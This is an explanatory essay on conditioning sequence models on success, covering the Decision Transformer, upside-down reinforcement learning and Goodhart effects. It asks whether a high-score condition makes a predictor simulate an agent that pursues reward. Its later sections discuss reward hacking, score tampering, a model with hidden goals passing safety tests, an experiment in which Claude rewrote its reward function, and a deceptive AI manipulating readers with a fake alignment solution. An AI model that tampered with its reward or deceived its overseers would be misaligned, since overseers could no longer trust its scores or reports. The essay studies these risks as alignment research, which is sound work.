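# Conditioning a sequence model on success, and whether it simulates an agent that pursues reward

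## What does it mean to condition a sequence model on success?

A sequence model is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Given the words "Paris is the capital of", for example, a good language model assigns most of the probability to "France". The items can also be chess moves, or a robot's sensor readings and motor commands. If an engineer sends the predicted commands to the motors, the model controls the robot, even though it was trained only to predict.

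Without conditioning, a sequence model acts roughly as well as whoever produced the records it learned from. Conditioning on success is a way to get better behaviour from it. Conditioning a model means giving it a piece of information and sampling from what it predicts given that information. Here the information is that the current record ends in a high score, or that a very able actor is producing it. The method interests people who work on AI safety because nobody trained the model to collect reward, yet the actor whose behaviour it continues may pursue reward.

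### Prediction, and what there is to predict

In training, the algorithm feeds the network the beginning of a recorded sequence, and the network outputs a probability for every item that could come next. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to give more probability to the item that actually came next. The penalty it reduces is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the network gave the item a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the item was a good choice, so if a chess player blundered, the network does best by predicting the blunder. To generate a new sequence, a user samples an item from the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The model's base distribution is what it predicts before anyone gives it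 information about success.

The terms for describing success come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The state is the situation at one moment, here the picture on the screen. An action is a move, such as moving the paddle left. The reward is a number received after each action, here the points for any brick that has just broken. The return is the sum of the rewards, so a player who scores 1, then 0, then 4 has a return of 5. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards.

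The return-to-go at a given step is the total reward from that step onward. For the player above, it is 5, then 4, then 4.

### The Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) put such records into a form that the architecture behind GPT could process. It represents each trajectory as a repeating triple of return-to-go, state and action, so the three steps of Breakout become 5, picture, left, 4, picture, right, 4, picture, left. Chen, Lu and colleagues used the return-to-go instead of the rewards themselves because they wanted each action to depend on future reward, which past rewards don't capture. The return-to-go must come before the action because this type of transformer computes each prediction only from earlier items.

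They then trained the network on stretches of these records, 20 steps long for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for the Atari games. At each state, the network had to predict the recorded action. They found that it did not also need to predict the states and returns to perform well. The network therefore learned only which action goes with a given history and remaining return. A trajectory that scored 2 is as valid a training example as one that scored 200, since it shows what play looks like when there are 2 points left to earn.

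During training the numbers are facts, worked out in hindsight from rewards that really arrived. At run time nobody knows the future, so the user makes the number up:

1. The user writes down a target return and the starting state.
2. The model predicts an action, and the user's program carries it out.
3. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target, appends the new target and state to the sequence, and goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

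If the target is 5 and the first reward is 1, the next entry is 4, as in the stored record. Subtracting each reward from the target keeps the growing sequence in the same form as the training data.

The targets in the Gym tasks, a standard set of simulated robots, are numbers in each task's own units. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues give 3600 for Hopper (a one-legged robot that has to hop forward), 5000 for Walker, 6000 for HalfCheetah and 50 for Reacher (an arm that has to touch a point). They set each target at expert level, except for HalfCheetah, where half of expert level worked better because the data held comparatively low scores. So "success" here means a number that someone chose with some knowledge of the task. The returns that the model collects broadly follow the target, so a user can also choose a mediocre number and get mediocre behaviour from the same weights.

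Training the same network on the Atari games without the return numbers is ordinary imitation, or behaviour cloning, and shows the base distribution directly. Compared with this baseline, including the return numbers roughly doubled the score on Breakout but made no real difference on Qbert.

### Short paths from random walks

In the same work, Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy problem. They built a random graph of 20 nodes and recorded 1,000 random walks on it, each 10 steps long. The reward is 0 at a goal node and −1 anywhere else, so the return is minus the number of steps the walk took to reach the goal. Because the walks were not directed toward the goal, most routes were bad and a few were short by chance.

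Suppose a walker at node A can step to B or C, and each step has a reward of −1. B has a direct link to the goal and one other exit, while C is at least two steps from the goal. Of 100 random walks through A, about 50 go to B, and about 25 of those step to the goal next. Without conditioning, B and C are equally likely. But every walk with a return of −2 went through B, so a model conditioned on that return should predict B with certainty. This requires no planning or policy improvement, because the short path was already in the recorded walks and conditioning selects it.

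The model can also produce routes that no single walk contains. If one walk went from A to B and then wandered off, and another went straight from B to the goal, the model can combine them into a path from A to the goal. Chen and colleagues found that 15.8% of the paths their model generated combined pieces of different walks in this way. Overall, its paths were close to the shortest possible length.

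According to the appendix, the network in this experiment also predicted the return-to-go, instead of being given a target. The researchers multiplied its probability for each path length k by (11 − k) to the tenth power, which weights a two-step path about 59,000 times as heavily as an eight-step one. Lengths to which the network assigns almost no probability still end up near zero, so the target remains realistic. But the researchers added this preference for the best return by hand to an accurate predictor, and they did not use it in their other experiments. The graph also suits the method because a move always reaches the chosen node, so a short walk is never due to luck.

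### Reward as input and reward as training signal

Standard reinforcement learning instead uses reward to update the model's weights, with the goal of finding a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that has the highest expected return. In the simplest version, the program plays an episode, and the algorithm then raises the probability of the actions it took in proportion to the return that followed. Over many episodes, the policy comes to favour actions that earned more reward. The finished policy need not receive reward as an input, because reward has already shaped its weights during training.

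A return-conditioned model is a sequence model that takes a target return as input and predicts the actions that go with it. Reward is part of the data, in the sequence next to the states, and changing it at run time changes the prediction but not the weights. The training objective has no term that grows with reward.

This reversal predates the Decision Transformer. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving the model rewards as commands, of the form "get so much reward within so much time", instead of having it predict them. Every pair of moments in a record yields one such command and the action that fulfilled it, so a single trial of 1,000 steps provides about half a million training examples. The companion paper, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019), defines the probability to be learned. Among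 all recorded segments that start in state s, last h steps and earn a total reward of r, the probability of action a is the share that began with a. This is the count in the graph example above with a time limit added.

Their illustration has four states. From the first state, one action earns 2 points and leads to a state where the only available action loses 1 point. The other action earns 1 point and ends the episode. A command for 1 point in one step calls for the second action, while a command for 1 point in two steps calls for the first, since 2 minus 1 is also 1. The best action therefore depends on the return requested and the number of steps in which to get it. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, describes the usual way to get good behaviour from such a system, which is to set the reward input to its maximum.

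Srivastava and colleagues state that their method "does not formally maximize expected returns", but they did let reward influence which data the model trained on. Their program kept only the best trajectories so far, trained on those, and then issued commands for returns between the average of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it. The new episodes went back into the store. Over enough rounds, this process moves the weights towards high reward, even though each training step is pure prediction. The distinction between reward as an input and reward as a training signal is therefore clear for a model that learns once from a fixed set of records, as the Decision Transformer did, but less clear for a model that goes on to train on its own successes.

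The forum post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* argues that conditioning on a high score differs in substance from maximizing the score. If a program adjusts the pixels of an image until an image classifier reports "cat" as strongly as possible, the result is a mess of whiskers and fur that doesn't look like a cat. If a user instead samples from a model of ordinary captioned images, on condition that the caption reads "cat", the result is an ordinary cat. Conditioning keeps the output similar to the data, whereas maximizing produces whatever scores highest. How similar the output stays depends on how the user sets the condition. The post distinguishes a fixed target, a target at some percentile of the returns seen so far, and a bias that grows exponentially with reward. Its author is most nervous about the exponential bias because it behaves much more like an optimizer.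 The tenth power in the graph example looks to me like a similar kind of bias.

### Prompts

A text prompt conditions a language model in the same way, and Chen and colleagues described the return numbers as "acting as a prompt for generation". The model's base distribution includes essays by students, journalists, cranks and experts. If a user opens with "The following essay is by a leading expert in the field", the model's probabilities shift towards the sort of text that follows such a sentence, and the essay usually gets more technical and careful.

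*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt as conditioning on the existence of a certain text, so that the model samples from a world in which that text appeared in its training data. Conditioning on a later event can also change the probability of earlier ones. In the paper's example, knowing that somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow makes it very likely that the treasure was there yesterday. A target return likewise concerns the end of the episode and changes what is probable at the beginning.

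They also point out that a user can condition only on observations, never directly on facts. People who are not experts can also write the opening sentence about the expert. The numbers in the Decision Transformer's training records were better evidence, because the researchers computed each one from the rewards that followed. The return-to-go also changes at every step as the environment gives rewards, while the label on an essay stays the same.

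### The predictor and the simulated agent

The rest of the subject depends on distinguishing the predictor from the simulated agent. The predictor is the network, trained only to predict accurately. The simulated agent is the actor whose behaviour the predictor is continuing. If the Breakout model is asked for 5 points, the simulated agent is a poor player, and if it is asked for 90, the agent is a much better one. The predictor has the same weights and the same skill at prediction in both cases, so simulating a poor player doesn't make it a worse predictor.

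The simulated agent need not be anyone in the data. For example, no walker in the data took the stitched paths on the graph. The agent also need not be one definite character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. It treats the model as holding a distribution of characters that fit the conversation so far, which narrows as the conversation goes on. In language models, these characters are often called personas. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to commercial AI assistants: the model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the short version of Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a user is talking "not to the AI itself but to a character".

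In Breakout, the game produces the next picture and the model supplies only the player's moves. A language model often has to produce the environment as well. Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a capable language model could simulate an author without some model of the world the author is writing about.

All of this assumes that the network is purely a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues note that a language model might instead be a loose collection of heuristics or an agent with its own aims, among other things, and they are unsure how well the assumption holds after further training on human feedback. They adopt it as a possibility worth working out. Under this assumption, the model makes the best prediction it can at each step and does not steer events to make later predictions easier. Hubinger and colleagues write that such predictors would never turn the world into a supercomputer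 to predict better, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that".

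## How could asking for success bring back an agent that pursues reward?

Hubinger and colleagues allow one exception to the harmlessness of a predictor, which is the case where it predicts a harmful agent. For ordinary text the exception may seldom matter. But a user who conditions on success asks for the actions of whoever does best, and the actors who do best may be the ones who pursue the score hardest. The worry that reward-seeking comes back this way rests on four premises and a conclusion:

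1. The predictor has no stake in outcomes. Training adjusts it only for accuracy.
2. To predict an actor well, the predictor must reproduce whatever drives the actor's choices.
3. A high score is evidence that an able actor produced the record.
4. The ablest actors search among possible actions for those that achieve their aims.
5. So the actions predicted after a high score are the actions of an optimizer.

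Suppose a network trains on the games of a chess program that looks six moves ahead. The network can memorize the program's replies to positions that recur, but in a new position it can predict the move reliably only by computing something close to what the program computes. Playing the predicted moves then produces a chess player that looks ahead, although nobody trained the network to win.

### The predictor has no stake in outcomes

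The pseudonymous researcher janus defended this premise in 2022. In training, the network's guesses never become part of the text it is predicting, so the algorithm can't favour guesses based on their consequences. janus therefore doesn't expect a pure predictor to try to improve itself or prevent people from switching it off, though an agent that valued accurate prediction might.

Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that move according to those laws. The same physics governs a cat and the mouse it chases. Likewise, a network will continue a story with the villain's plan as readily as with the accident that ruins it.

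The prediction orthogonality thesis, which janus derives from this, holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that optimize toward any objective, at any level of competence up to a ceiling set by the model's own power. An older orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. If agents are also predictable in principle, the newer thesis follows.

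The thesis concerns what a predictor can simulate, and leaves open what it will simulate after a given condition. The predictor could simulate a reward maximizer or a player who loves the game and ignores the score. The thesis also assumes that training produces a network that only predicts. janus states this assumption openly and adds a smaller qualification, that later computations in the network use earlier ones. Training therefore also adjusts how the network processes early words to improve its predictions of later ones. This means the predictions are not wholly separate, but the text stays fixed, so the network gets no practice at changing it.

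Commercial assistants fit the premise less well, because developers train them further after the prediction stage. Anthropic is confident that the persona selection model explains an important part of how its assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete explanation.

### Reproducing what drives the actor

A language model is trained only on text, with no direct evidence of what the writers believed or wanted. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions anyway, because these help to predict the next word. In his example, to plausibly continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to infer something about what else a person with this odd belief would believe. Andreas also argues that these representations shape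 the text the model generates, much as a real author's state of mind would.

He illustrates both with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is ten statements by a single author, with no label showing which kind of author wrote it. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. About a third of the articles it then generated were consistent with the first kind of author, a third with the second, and the rest only with the authors who believe everything. So the network kept to one author's beliefs within an article, even though the encyclopedia contradicts itself.

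A simple classifier also identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth item with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average state for articles by the first kind of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

This is good evidence that prediction alone can teach a network to infer who is writing. It is weaker evidence for the premise about drives, because these authors have beliefs but no aims. They list statements at random, so the network never has to work out how someone would reach a goal.

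The example in Andreas's paper that comes closest to a goal uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered about 38% truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, raised this to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions, so the difference came from the sort of author each described. But even with the Professor Smith prompt, 42% of the answers were not truthful, and answering a question truthfully requires much less than pursuing a goal through a series of obstacles.

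There is also an objection to the premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, points out that somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer of the list only had to multiply, but a network that predicts the list from left to right has to factor the product, which is much harder. So prediction is a different task from the one the actor performed, and a network can do it by different means.

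A reviewer of janus's account concluded that language models mostly do whatever is needed to predict the next word, rather than simulating the writer's mind step by step. janus's defenders reply that janus never claimed the network does this internally. They take the account to describe the text produced when the network runs repeatedly on its own output.

For the argument about success, it is enough that the predicted actions depend on the actor's goal in the way that the actor's own choices would. Training can enforce that dependence only in situations that appear in the data. A network could match a goal-directed actor in those situations by using many rules of thumb, and then act differently from the actor in new ones. Rules of thumb would probably fail early in the chess example because positions vary so much, but they might never fail in a game where the same few situations recur.

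Andreas describes another obstacle. Planning methods often involve a branching search of unlimited length, while a network of fixed depth does a fixed amount of computation for each word. A model might therefore represent that an author is planning carefully and still be unable to carry out the plan. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this but uses up some of the model's limited context. Andreas was writing in 2022 about models with a context of a few thousand words. Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, so the limit is looser now.

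### Able actors and what they do

A model conditioned on a high score is usually described as imitating a skilled player. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, for example, says the model tries to play like a human who gets a high score. But a high score can also come from luck, as in the random walks of Chen and colleagues, where no walker was heading for the goal. At the other extreme, Hubinger and colleagues worry that the most likely author of a text beyond human ability is an AI system.

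Capable actors also don't always search. A chess program does, but a good tennis player returns most serves by trained habit. janus notes that the people whose actions appear in text rarely act optimally for their goals, because they are hasty, inconsistent and bound by custom. How strongly success implies search probably depends on the task. Habit is enough for a short task that the actor has done many times, while looking ahead helps in a long and unfamiliar one.

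Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) is a story about how an optimizer might appear even when neither the network nor its character is one. A developer has built a very capable language model that has no wants or memory and cannot plan beyond the few seconds of thought that go into one output. The prompt describes it as smart, helpful, concise and truthful. The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all of that code.

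The model could give this answer without any hidden motive, because it was continuing the words of a helpful and clever assistant, and such an assistant would know that language models can write and run simple programs. In Veedrac's story, the developer reads the program and declines to run it. If someone did run it, copies of the program might start to improve and coordinate one another until the system as a whole forcefully pursued paperclips, although no single part had that goal.

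The later stages of the story are speculative and require a model that writes nearly faultless code. In a comment on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, one reader objected that it rests on a metaphor. He also took it to claim that agency is independent of optimization power, which he considered false on any reasonable definition of the two. The early stage is more persuasive because it requires only that a good answer to a request can be a program that searches, which is plainly sometimes true. But the goal in the story comes from the user's question, so the program pursues paperclips rather than reward.

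### Christiano's five routes

Conditioning on success is one of several ways for goals to enter a language model's behaviour. When a forum user asked why a text predictor would ever start to pursue goals, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed five:

1. The model imitates an agent.
2. Someone uses the model to predict which actions would have led to a given consequence. The text might state what happened at eight o'clock and leave the model to fill in what was done at seven to cause it.
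3. A sufficiently powerful model comes to do some goal-directed reasoning because this helps it to predict, and the reasoning generalizes in unpredictable ways.
4. Developers fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning. This may turn the model's existing reasoning from prediction towards reward, shift the model into imitating an agent that would get a particularly high reward, or create goal-directed behaviour from nothing.
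5. An outer program asks the model to predict the consequences of many possible actions, and picks an action on that basis.

Christiano thought imitation was the most common of these in practice, and fairly safe as long as the person being imitated has good aims. He expected people to move on to predicting actions from consequences, to reinforcement learning and to outer programs, because these are more productive than imitation alone, especially once models surpass people.

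The model of Chen and colleagues predicts actions from a consequence, the desired return. This can produce behaviour that looks purposeful without any able actor to imitate. Given a record that the ball went into the net, the most likely earlier events are those that tend to put balls into nets, whether or not a skilled player was on the pitch. In such a case, conditioning on the outcome selects the actions, as a planner otherwise would, and the goal is the one the user wrote down. By the argument from the four premises, the most likely explanation may also include a person who was aiming at the net.

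If the predictor itself reasoned toward goals, the premise that it has no stake in outcomes would be false. Christiano suggested that this could happen because computation is scarce. A network has to choose what to process and what to store for later, and across varied inputs it may choose better by anticipating the results of each choice than by following fixed rules. Training would then favour networks that do so. He called this risk more speculative than the others and had seen no concerning examples, but it worried him most, since a model with its own goal might predict well and pass safety tests only because doing so served that goal.

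Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can resemble conditioning closely. Suppose developers reward a model for its texts, but subtract a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the probabilities p(x) that the original model gave to each text x. The policy that scores best under this rule gives x a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the reward. If β is 1, as janus points out, this is the same as conditioning the original model on a piece of evidence whose strength the reward measures. By janus's account, the leading laboratories used values nearer 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. A text whose reward is higher by 0.01 gains about 1% in relative probability if β is 1, and a factor of about 22,000 if β is 0.001. Real training stops long before it reaches that optimum, so the formula indicates only the direction of the pressure.

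Repeatedly training a model on its own successes has a similar effect. A commenter on *Decision Transformer Tool AIs are secret agent AIs* agrees that a model has to simulate goal-directed agents to predict their records well. But a pure predictor must also cover every other possibility, which dilutes the goal-directed part. Each round of training improves quality at the expense of variety, and the commenter expects this to make the model more goal-directed.

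### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The phrase "the actions of an optimizer" could mean several things, and the premises support some of these meanings better than others. For example, researchers might train a sequence model on the records of many cleaning robots, each of which earns a point whenever a sensor in its bin registers an item of rubbish. A user then asks the model for a very high return.

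The weakest conclusion is that the model will behave competently, so that the robot it controls picks up a lot of rubbish. This requires that the records contain effective cleaning and that the model has learned which actions go with high returns. The random walks met equivalent conditions, and they contained no agent with an aim.

A stronger conclusion is that the simulated agent has a goal of its own, so that if someone blocks the usual corridor, the robot finds another way to the rubbish. That conclusion also requires that the successful robots in the records chose their actions to reach a goal, and that the network learned this way of choosing well enough to apply it in new circumstances. The goal may differ from what the user had in mind when typing the number.

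How long such a goal lasts is uncertain. janus observes that when the scene changes in a generated text, a character can vanish along with its aims. A robot given the same kind of target at every step has no change of scene, so a simulated goal might last for the whole task.

The strongest conclusion is that the agent's goal is reward itself. A robot with this goal would tip out its bin and fill it again, or tap the sensor. For the model to act this way, some actors in the data must have cared more about the score than the floor, and the user's condition must favour them over the others. An ordinary high return doesn't favour them, because a robot that wants clean floors and a robot that wants points earn about the same while the sensor works properly. A return that only sensor-tapping could reach would favour the robot that wants points.

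Training data could include actors that pursue reward itself. People sometimes play a game purely for points, some programs plan by searching for the highest score, and many texts describe AI systems that crave reward. So conditioning on success could bring back reward-seeking, but the four premises alone don't establish that it does, because they don't specify which aims able actors pursue.

### What the argument concedes to Turner

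Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent does not end up optimizing reward. He was writing about the common kind of reinforcement learning, in which reward makes the actions that preceded it more probable. There, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish away, training strengthens its routines for recognizing and grabbing rubbish. Training makes the robot want reward only if thoughts about reward were already guiding it.

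Turner also rejects the reply that training selects agents for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but they did not come to aim at that. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in a maze, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for reaching the target.

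Someone who makes the argument from conditioning can accept nearly all of this. A model that learns once from fixed records receives no reward in training, so there is even less reason to expect the network to value it. Turner's point about selection also applies, because conditioning on a high return favours whatever else is correlated with high returns. The disagreement is about where a motive can come from. Turner holds that thoughts about reward must occur in the agent before reward can strengthen them, but a predictor can learn such thoughts from other actors' records without receiving any reward itself.

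Turner has since moved some way towards this view. In a later essay he wrote that he had not fully understood in 2022 that language models begin reinforcement learning with a concept of reward. Their training text also describes clever AIs as pursuing it, and a model that comes to represent itself as a clever AI could behave that way. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

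He warns against treating reward hacking as proof of such a motive. A model that passes tests by writing the expected answers into its program has found an unintended route to a high score, but it need not care about the score. In an experiment that nudged the language model Claude in stages towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials by Turner's count. This result supports his view of models trained with reward, but it is much weaker evidence about a model asked to continue the record of an agent that cares above all about its score.

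### Which premises are open to test

The premise that the predictor has no preferences about outcomes is the hardest to test by experiment. The training procedure gives good reason to believe it, but a network with hidden goals might predict just as well and behave just as well under observation.

Researchers can test the rest more easily. They can look inside a network for a representation of the actor and alter it, as Andreas did with the encyclopedia. They can also combine records from actors of known kinds, ask the model for a high return, and check which kind it behaves like. To distinguish search from habit, they can change the task so that the familiar route to a high return no longer works.

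Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, which gives a test of the claim that the goal is reward. The result is harder to interpret for a return-conditioned model, because the user has explicitly asked for a particular return. If the model takes the reward and leaves the task undone, it may be simulating an agent that wants reward, or it may only be predicting actions that match the requested return. In the discussion under Christiano's list, Martín Soto doubted that it matters much whether the agent is simulated, since the problem has only moved one step back.

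A language model's written reasoning also does not settle whether it pursues reward. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, Turner sees four possible explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, echoing what people write about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

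## What kind of actor does the model infer from a high score?

The four premises do not determine which of the able actors in the records the model should infer from a high score. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post that builds on janus's work, describes a generative model as returning worlds that meet a condition, each weighted by how likely it was to begin with. The same weighting applies to actors. A user who asks for 10,000 points doesn't specify who scored them, so an accurate predictor has to divide its probability among all the actors who might have.

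Bayes' rule gives the division. The probability of a type of actor, given a score, is proportional to the product of two numbers. One is the prior, which is how common the type was before anyone mentioned a score. The other is the chance that an actor of this type reaches the score. In symbols,

P(actor | score) = P(actor) · P(score | actor) / P(score),

where P(score) is the sum of the products over all types, so that the probabilities add up to one. The predicted action is then a mixture of what each type would do on the way to that score, weighted by these probabilities. The network need not carry out the calculation in this form, but a perfect predictor would give the same answers as one that did.

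### An invented example

Suppose a model trains on a million recorded plays of an online arcade game. Ordinary players produced 900,000, experts produced 99,000, and a strong optimizer produced 1,000. The optimizer here is a program that searches for the moves that earn the most points. A good score is 10,000 points and an extreme score is 100,000. All the numbers are invented.

| Actor | Prior | Chance of a good score | Probability after a good score | Chance of an extreme score | Probability after an extreme score |
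|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player | 0.90 | 0.01 | 15% | 0.000001 | 0.2% |
| Expert | 0.099 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.0001 | 2% |
| Strong optimizer | 0.001 | 0.9 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 98% |

About 9,000 of the ordinary players' records reach a good score, along with 49,500 of the experts' and 900 of the program's. The program is more likely than an expert to reach a good score, but less than twice as likely, and experts are 99 times as common. A model asked for a good score will therefore mostly play like an expert.

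At the extreme score, the million records should contain about one from an ordinary player, ten from experts and 500 from the program. The program is 5,000 times as likely as an expert to reach this score, which outweighs its rarity. A user who raises the target from good to extreme, hoping for a slightly better expert, will most likely get the program instead.

The inference depends on the prior as well as the score. If only one record in a billion came from the program, a billion records would contain, on average, about 10,800 extreme scores by people and 0.5 by the program. Given an extreme score, the probability that the program produced it would be about 0.005%, and the model would play like an expert having a very lucky day. The two explanations would be equally likely if the program had produced about one record in 46,000. The same request can therefore lead one model to simulate an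 optimizer and another to simulate a lucky human, depending on what each model learned about who plays the game.

The user leaves the circumstances unstated as well as the actor. If one record in 1,000 came from an easier version of the game, in which experts reach 100,000 points half the time, that would add about 50 expert records at the extreme score and lower the program's share from 98% to 89%. Hubinger and colleagues raise the same possibility for text. A model asked for astonishingly good research might infer a world in which the field is further along, which would limit how strange the inferred author has to be.

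### An actor who alters the score

In the table, the strong optimizer earns its points by playing. Suppose instead that 900 of its 1,000 records come from an honest version of the program and 100 come from a version that breaks into the scoring system and writes in a score. If each version reaches the extreme score half the time, 450 of the extreme-score records come from the honest version and 50 from the tampering one. Asking for the extreme score therefore leaves the ratio between them at nine to one.

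As with the cleaning robots, a score that both versions reach equally often multiplies both priors by the same number, so it can't separate them. Asking for a higher score can't improve the ratio and can easily make it worse. At a score that honest play reaches only once in 1,000 attempts, the honest program would produce about one record, while the tampering one, which can write in any number, would still produce 50 records. The score could be evidence for the honest program only if tampering were unreliable, for example because the operators usually notice it and void the run.

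A user might hope to rule out tampering by conditioning on something besides the score. Hubinger and colleagues explain the limits of this with an example from Christiano and others, in which a model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The camera shows the same picture whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and put a screen in front of the lens, so conditioning on the picture doesn't favour either case. More cameras help if the thief can't fool all of them. In the arcade game, a recording of the screen would expose a program that edits only the scoreboard, but not one that also edits the recording.

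### When a high score stops selecting for quality

A score can also be wrong without anyone tampering with it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score U as the sum of true quality V and an error X, and ask what happens to V as the user demands ever higher U. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They mainly study fine-tuning language models on a learned reward, but they also prove two results about conditioning.

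The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier forum post that became part of the paper, starts with the case where quality and error are both normally distributed. Extreme values of a normal variable become rare very quickly. Of the outcomes at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are five or more above it. A high total therefore most likely combines moderate quality with moderate error, so raising the threshold still selects for somewhat higher quality.

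Other quantities have heavy tails, meaning their chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx). When the sum of two such quantities is very large, usually one of them is very large and the other is ordinary. If the error has the heavier tail, the error is usually the large one.

The first result of Kwa and colleagues on conditioning assumes that the error X and the quality V are independent, that X is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and that V has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold t rises, the expected quality of records with U above t then approaches the average quality of all records. The second result assumes that errors above t + 1 become negligibly rare compared with errors above t as t rises, and that V has no upper limit. The expected quality of records with U above t then grows without bound.

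Average quality can rise and then collapse as the score threshold increases. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score equals quality except in one record in 10,000, where a fault in the counter adds 8 points. Among records that score 3 or more, 93% have no fault, and the average quality is about 3.1. Among records that score 5 or more, 99.7% have the fault, and the average quality is about 0.02. Quality starts to matter again as the threshold nears 8, because the fault alone no longer guarantees that a record passes. If the errors were heavy-tailed instead of fixed in size, larger faults could still pass each higher threshold, so average quality would not recover.

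*When is Goodhart catastrophic* applies the model to a plan for getting safety research out of an AI by sampling documents and keeping only those that human judges rate very highly. V is the quality of a proposal and X is the judges' error. If the judges' largest mistakes are not rare enough, the top-rated proposals will be the ones the judges are most wrong about.

One commenter found the independence assumption implausible in this application. Expert judges may form good opinions of ordinary proposals, but a proposal that contains superhumanly clever manipulation breaks the link between rating and quality, and the resulting error is nothing like random noise. I think this is right, and that this is where error becomes tampering. If the error is independent, the worst outcome is that selection achieves nothing. Another commenter objected to calling that "catastrophic". A co-author of the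 post replied that independence rules out anything worse, and that cases where pursuing the score actively damages the goal need a different model.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how the good result can fail when error is not independent of quality. Quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, with a standard deviation of 2 for records of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and no error for the rest. Scoring the best records more accurately hurts here, because luck can no longer raise their scores. At a threshold of 6, lucky middling records outnumber truly excellent ones by about a million to one. The paper gives the limit of expected quality, as the threshold rises, as 0. Working it through gives 1, since middling records near the top of their range need the least luck, but in either case expected quality stops improving. If the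 error had been independent, with a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, expected quality would have risen by about a fifth of a point for each extra point of score.

They also checked the error in practice, using two publicly available reward models, which are networks trained to score text as human raters would. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts that a chatbot had generated. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case on random input. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores and found only modest gains, on strings the chatbot would almost never produce. This is mildly reassuring about those models but less so about conditioning in general, because a light-tailed score is only evidence of light-tailed error, and they think that error and quality are probably not independent.

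### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the hidden author could be a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of its users. They compare a request for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 with the same request in 2022. The most likely source in 1990 was a pair of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. Between those years, the prior probability of strong chess programs rose, and so did their level of play. Either change is enough to shift the inference.

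Hubinger and colleagues describe a small example of a language model attributing text to an AI. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", and it produced a bland essay about job losses and misuse. They then prompted it with "This article was written by", and it filled in "an AI writer". They conclude that, by the end of the essay, the model assigned most of its probability to the author being an AI.

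The example is weak evidence, mostly for reasons they give themselves. OpenAI had trained the model further after the prediction stage, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. When they asked for the author straight after the title, the model filled in "Sophia" instead. They suggest that the style of its own essay may have made the model more likely to name an AI as the author, or that AI-written articles simply tend to end with a line about authorship. The same prompts also gave different outputs when they tried them again later.

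Chess programs are harmless authors, but a request for a sufficiently improbable text can make a dangerous author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a full solution to the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), dated one year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce this in a year. A deceptive superintelligent AI might publish something that looks like a solution to manipulate its readers. Both explanations are improbable, but a good predictor has to compare them, and the deceptive AI may be the more probable author.

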